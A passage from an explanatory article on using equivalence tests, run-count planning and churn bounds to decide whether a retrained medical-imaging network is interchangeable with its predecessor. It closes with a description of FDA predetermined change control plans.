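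Low churn is also no proof of quality. A network that calls every retina healthy has no churn at all.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Developers often retrain a network a few times and mistakenly take the lack of a statistically significant difference in accuracy to show that the old and new versions perform equally well. An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference and rejects this assumption only if the evidence against it is strong. Two or three runs rarely provide enough evidence, and the fewer the runs, the more likely the test is to miss a real difference.

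It is also a mistake to assume that any real difference rules out equivalence. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, compared two settings for fine-tuning the language model BERT, using 25 pairs of runs. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy differed by 0.40 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The difference is clearly real, but anyone who can tolerate a one-point difference may treat the settings as equivalent.

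### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let $\Delta$ be the true average difference in accuracy between networks from the new training procedure and networks from the old one, and let $\delta$ be the equivalence margin. The hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ |\Delta|\ge\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1:\ |\Delta|<\delta.$$

The test assumes $H_0$, that the difference is too large, until the data show otherwise. The usual version, two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. One test checks whether $\Delta$ is above $-\delta$ and the other whether it is below $\delta$:

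$$\frac{\hat\Delta+\delta}{\mathrm{SE}}>t^*\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\hat\Delta-\delta}{\mathrm{SE}}<-t^*.$$

Here $\hat\Delta$ is the measured difference, and SE is its standard error, which is how much $\hat\Delta$ would typically vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. The critical value $t^*$ limits the chance of a false pass to 5% in each test, and is larger when there are fewer runs. Both tests must succeed to establish equivalence.

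Together, the two conditions mean that the networks pass if the interval from $\hat\Delta-t^*\mathrm{SE}$ to $\hat\Delta+t^*\mathrm{SE}$ lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. This is a 90% confidence interval because it leaves 5% on each side. The overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still only 5%, since the true difference can't be both too high and too low. Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval with the margin, so that readers who prefer another margin can draw their own conclusion.

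### Training runs and test items

The standard error has to reflect two kinds of chance. Another seed would have produced a slightly better or worse network, and another set of test photographs would have been slightly easier or harder. If the first source has variance $\sigma^2$, the second has variance $v$, and every run uses its own fresh test items, the average accuracy of $n$ runs has the variance

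$$\frac{\sigma^2+v}{n}.$$

A larger test set reduces $v$ but does not change $\sigma^2$. We therefore learn a lot about one network by testing it on a million photographs, but very little about the network trained from the next seed.

Knopov and Shvai simulated what happens when researchers ignore the seeds. They calculated 95% confidence intervals by resampling only the test images, a common practice. When seeds had a large effect, these intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, however many runs there were. Resampling both runs and images raised this to 84% with two runs and to about 95% with five to eight.

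Developers usually test all their runs on the same items. An unusually hard test set therefore lowers every score, and most of this effect cancels out when they compare the scores. The spread between runs already includes all the variation that matters for that test set, so adding a separate allowance for items would count some of it twice. For BERT models classifying film reviews, this double counting would have raised the required number of runs per method from 5 to 20.

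However, the conclusion applies only to that test set. Suppose the new procedure does worse on photographs from one hospital, which supplied very few of the test photographs. More training runs would not reveal the problem, because every run would be evaluated on the same unrepresentative test set.

### How many runs?

Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the score between runs and the two procedures are truly equal, an 80% chance of passing requires roughly

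$$n\ge\frac{17.1\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each procedure, plus a small correction when $n$ is low. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs.

They developed the method after one of Knopov's experiments failed to show that two training methods were equivalent. The experiment used AUROC, which measures how well a network ranks one group of images above another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The methods' scores differed by 0.006, which was within the equivalence margin of 0.01, but each method had only two runs. With $s$ at about 0.008, the chance of passing the test was around 3% even if the methods were identical. For an 80% chance, each method would have needed 12 runs if they were identical, or 42 if the true difference was 0.006.

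The number of runs needed depends heavily on the task. On one small language test, where BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.1 points between seeds, testing equivalence with a margin of one point would take 636 runs of each procedure. On the sentence test mentioned above, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, and the minimum of five runs that Knopov and Shvai recommend would be enough.

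Owners rarely know $s$ in advance, so they need a pilot experiment to estimate it. In a collection of 1,000 small networks, pilots of five runs tended to underestimate the spread, and the experiments planned from them passed only 60% to 66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the spread raised the rate to 78% to 80% but required about one and a half times as many runs. A pilot can also miss rare failures. If 5% of runs fail badly, like some of the language models trained with unlucky seeds, five runs will include no failure 77% of the time. The owner can't judge from an average whether such failures are acceptable, so they should look at every run.

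### Ten runs, three runs and fifty disagreements

Suppose the clinic accepts a difference in accuracy of up to one percentage point. Its supplier trains pairs of networks, one with the old procedure and one with the new, using the same seed within each pair, and tests them all on the same photographs. The new networks are 0.2 points more accurate on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.95 points across pairs.

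| | Ten pairs | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Critical value $t^*$ | 1.83 | 2.92 |
| 90% interval | −0.35 to 0.75 | −1.4 to 1.8 |
| Significantly different from zero? | no | no |
| Equivalent within ±1 point? | yes | not shown |

An ordinary significance test gives the same answer in both columns, but only the ten-pair column shows equivalence. With three pairs and this spread, the supplier would have failed even if the measured difference had been zero, because the interval would have run from −1.6 to 1.6. Such a failure shows that the experiment was too small to rule out an important difference, not that the procedures differ.

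Knopov and Shvai compared two training algorithms on CIFAR-10 using ten pairs of small networks. The 90% interval for the difference between the algorithms was −0.80 to 0.77 points, which passes the equivalence test. If they had used only three of those ten pairs, just 3% of the possible selections would have passed.

Equal accuracy leaves churn open, so the clinic also compares the network it uses now with the one it intends to install. They disagree on 50 of 1,000 photographs. If the photographs are a random sample, the one-sided 95% upper bound on churn is approximately

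$$0.05+1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{1000}}\approx0.061,$$

or 6.1%. An exact calculation gives a slightly higher bound, about 6.3%. The clinic could accept the new network with a churn margin of 7% but not with one of 5%, even though the measured churn is exactly 5%. For a margin of 2%, it could allow at most 12 disagreements in 1,000. If many patients contributed photographs of both eyes, the photographs are not independent and the true bound is higher.

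The churn bound applies only to these two networks. The test on the ten pairs compared the two training procedures, using one set of photographs. The clinic may need both results because it will install a particular network now and expects the supplier to use the same procedure again next year.

Even the accuracy of the particular network must be tested separately. Suppose there are only two diagnoses, and the new network corrects 26 of the old one's errors and makes 24 new ones, which accounts for the 50 disagreements. It is again 0.2 points more accurate, but the standard error from the choice of photographs is $\sqrt{50}/1000$, or 0.71 points. The 90% interval is −0.96 to 1.36, so the network fails the equivalence test. Extra training runs would not narrow this interval. With 3,000 photographs and the same rates of change, the interval would be −0.47 to 0.87, and the network would pass.

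### Testing a concept score

The same reasoning could apply to concept similarity. Knopov and Shvai say their method can be used with other scores that give one number per run, such as calibration error, though they did not try it on concept similarity.

Suppose the supplier trains ten networks with the old procedure and ten with the new one, and measures how well each network's activations predict the important concepts of the clinic's present network. The old procedure gives similarities between 0.87 and 0.91, with a mean of 0.890. The new one has a mean of 0.878, so the difference is −0.012, and its standard error is 0.006. Only a fall in similarity matters, so one test is enough. The lower 95% bound is

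$$-0.012-1.73\times0.006\approx-0.022.$$

The new procedure passes if the clinic has decided to tolerate a fall of 0.03, and fails if it tolerates only 0.02.

Comparing each network with the clinic's present one gives ten separate results for each procedure. Comparing the ten networks with one another would give 45 results that aren't separate, because each network appears in nine pairs. The supplier should also average several concept extractions for each network, so that randomness in the extraction doesn't cause most of the spread. Similarities close to 1 have little room to rise, which skews their distribution, so a simulation should check that the test still works.

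Checking a single updated network against the seed-to-seed range is quicker and can expose a large change. But a score inside the range, like any finding of "no significant difference", does not establish equivalence. An unstable training procedure also produces a wider range, which makes the check easier to pass. The clinic should therefore still set its own margin before seeing the results.

### What justifies a margin?

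Knopov and Shvai argue that the margin should be the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In their case study, one training method was more complicated to use than the other, and they judged that a gain of less than 0.01 in AUROC would not justify the added complexity.

The clinic can set its margin for churn in the same way. If its doctors have time to recheck 60 changed diagnoses in every 1,000, the margin is 6%, and the network with 50 disagreements narrowly fails. The clinic might set a stricter margin for severe cases and no limit on changes that correct errors.

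Churn between networks trained by the old procedure with different seeds shows whether a margin is realistic. If two such networks already disagree on 5% of photographs, almost no update will meet a margin of 2%. That is a reason to use bagging or keep the old network for longer rather than raise the margin. The owner should write the margin down before the runs start, because the temptation to raise it will be strong if a narrow margin requires hundreds of runs.

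A margin for concept similarity is much harder to justify, because a fall of 0.03 has no direct meaning for a patient. The supplier would have to show that networks whose similarity fell by that much still gave acceptably similar diagnoses. The supplier may be unable to show this, because representational similarity has tracked output differences only loosely in other networks. In that case, the clinic should base its decision on the outputs.

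### How the FDA handles retrained medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices agree on future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan submitted with the application to sell the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), follows a first final version from December 2024. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, but some modifications still require one, as Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical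 Devices* (2025) explains. The evidence for a retrained network therefore depends largely on a validation method that the manufacturer sets out before retraining. The clinic's supplier could use the plan to set in advance its test photographs, its margins for accuracy and churn, and its number of training runs. Other countries may adopt similar rules, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how regulators can introduce such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.
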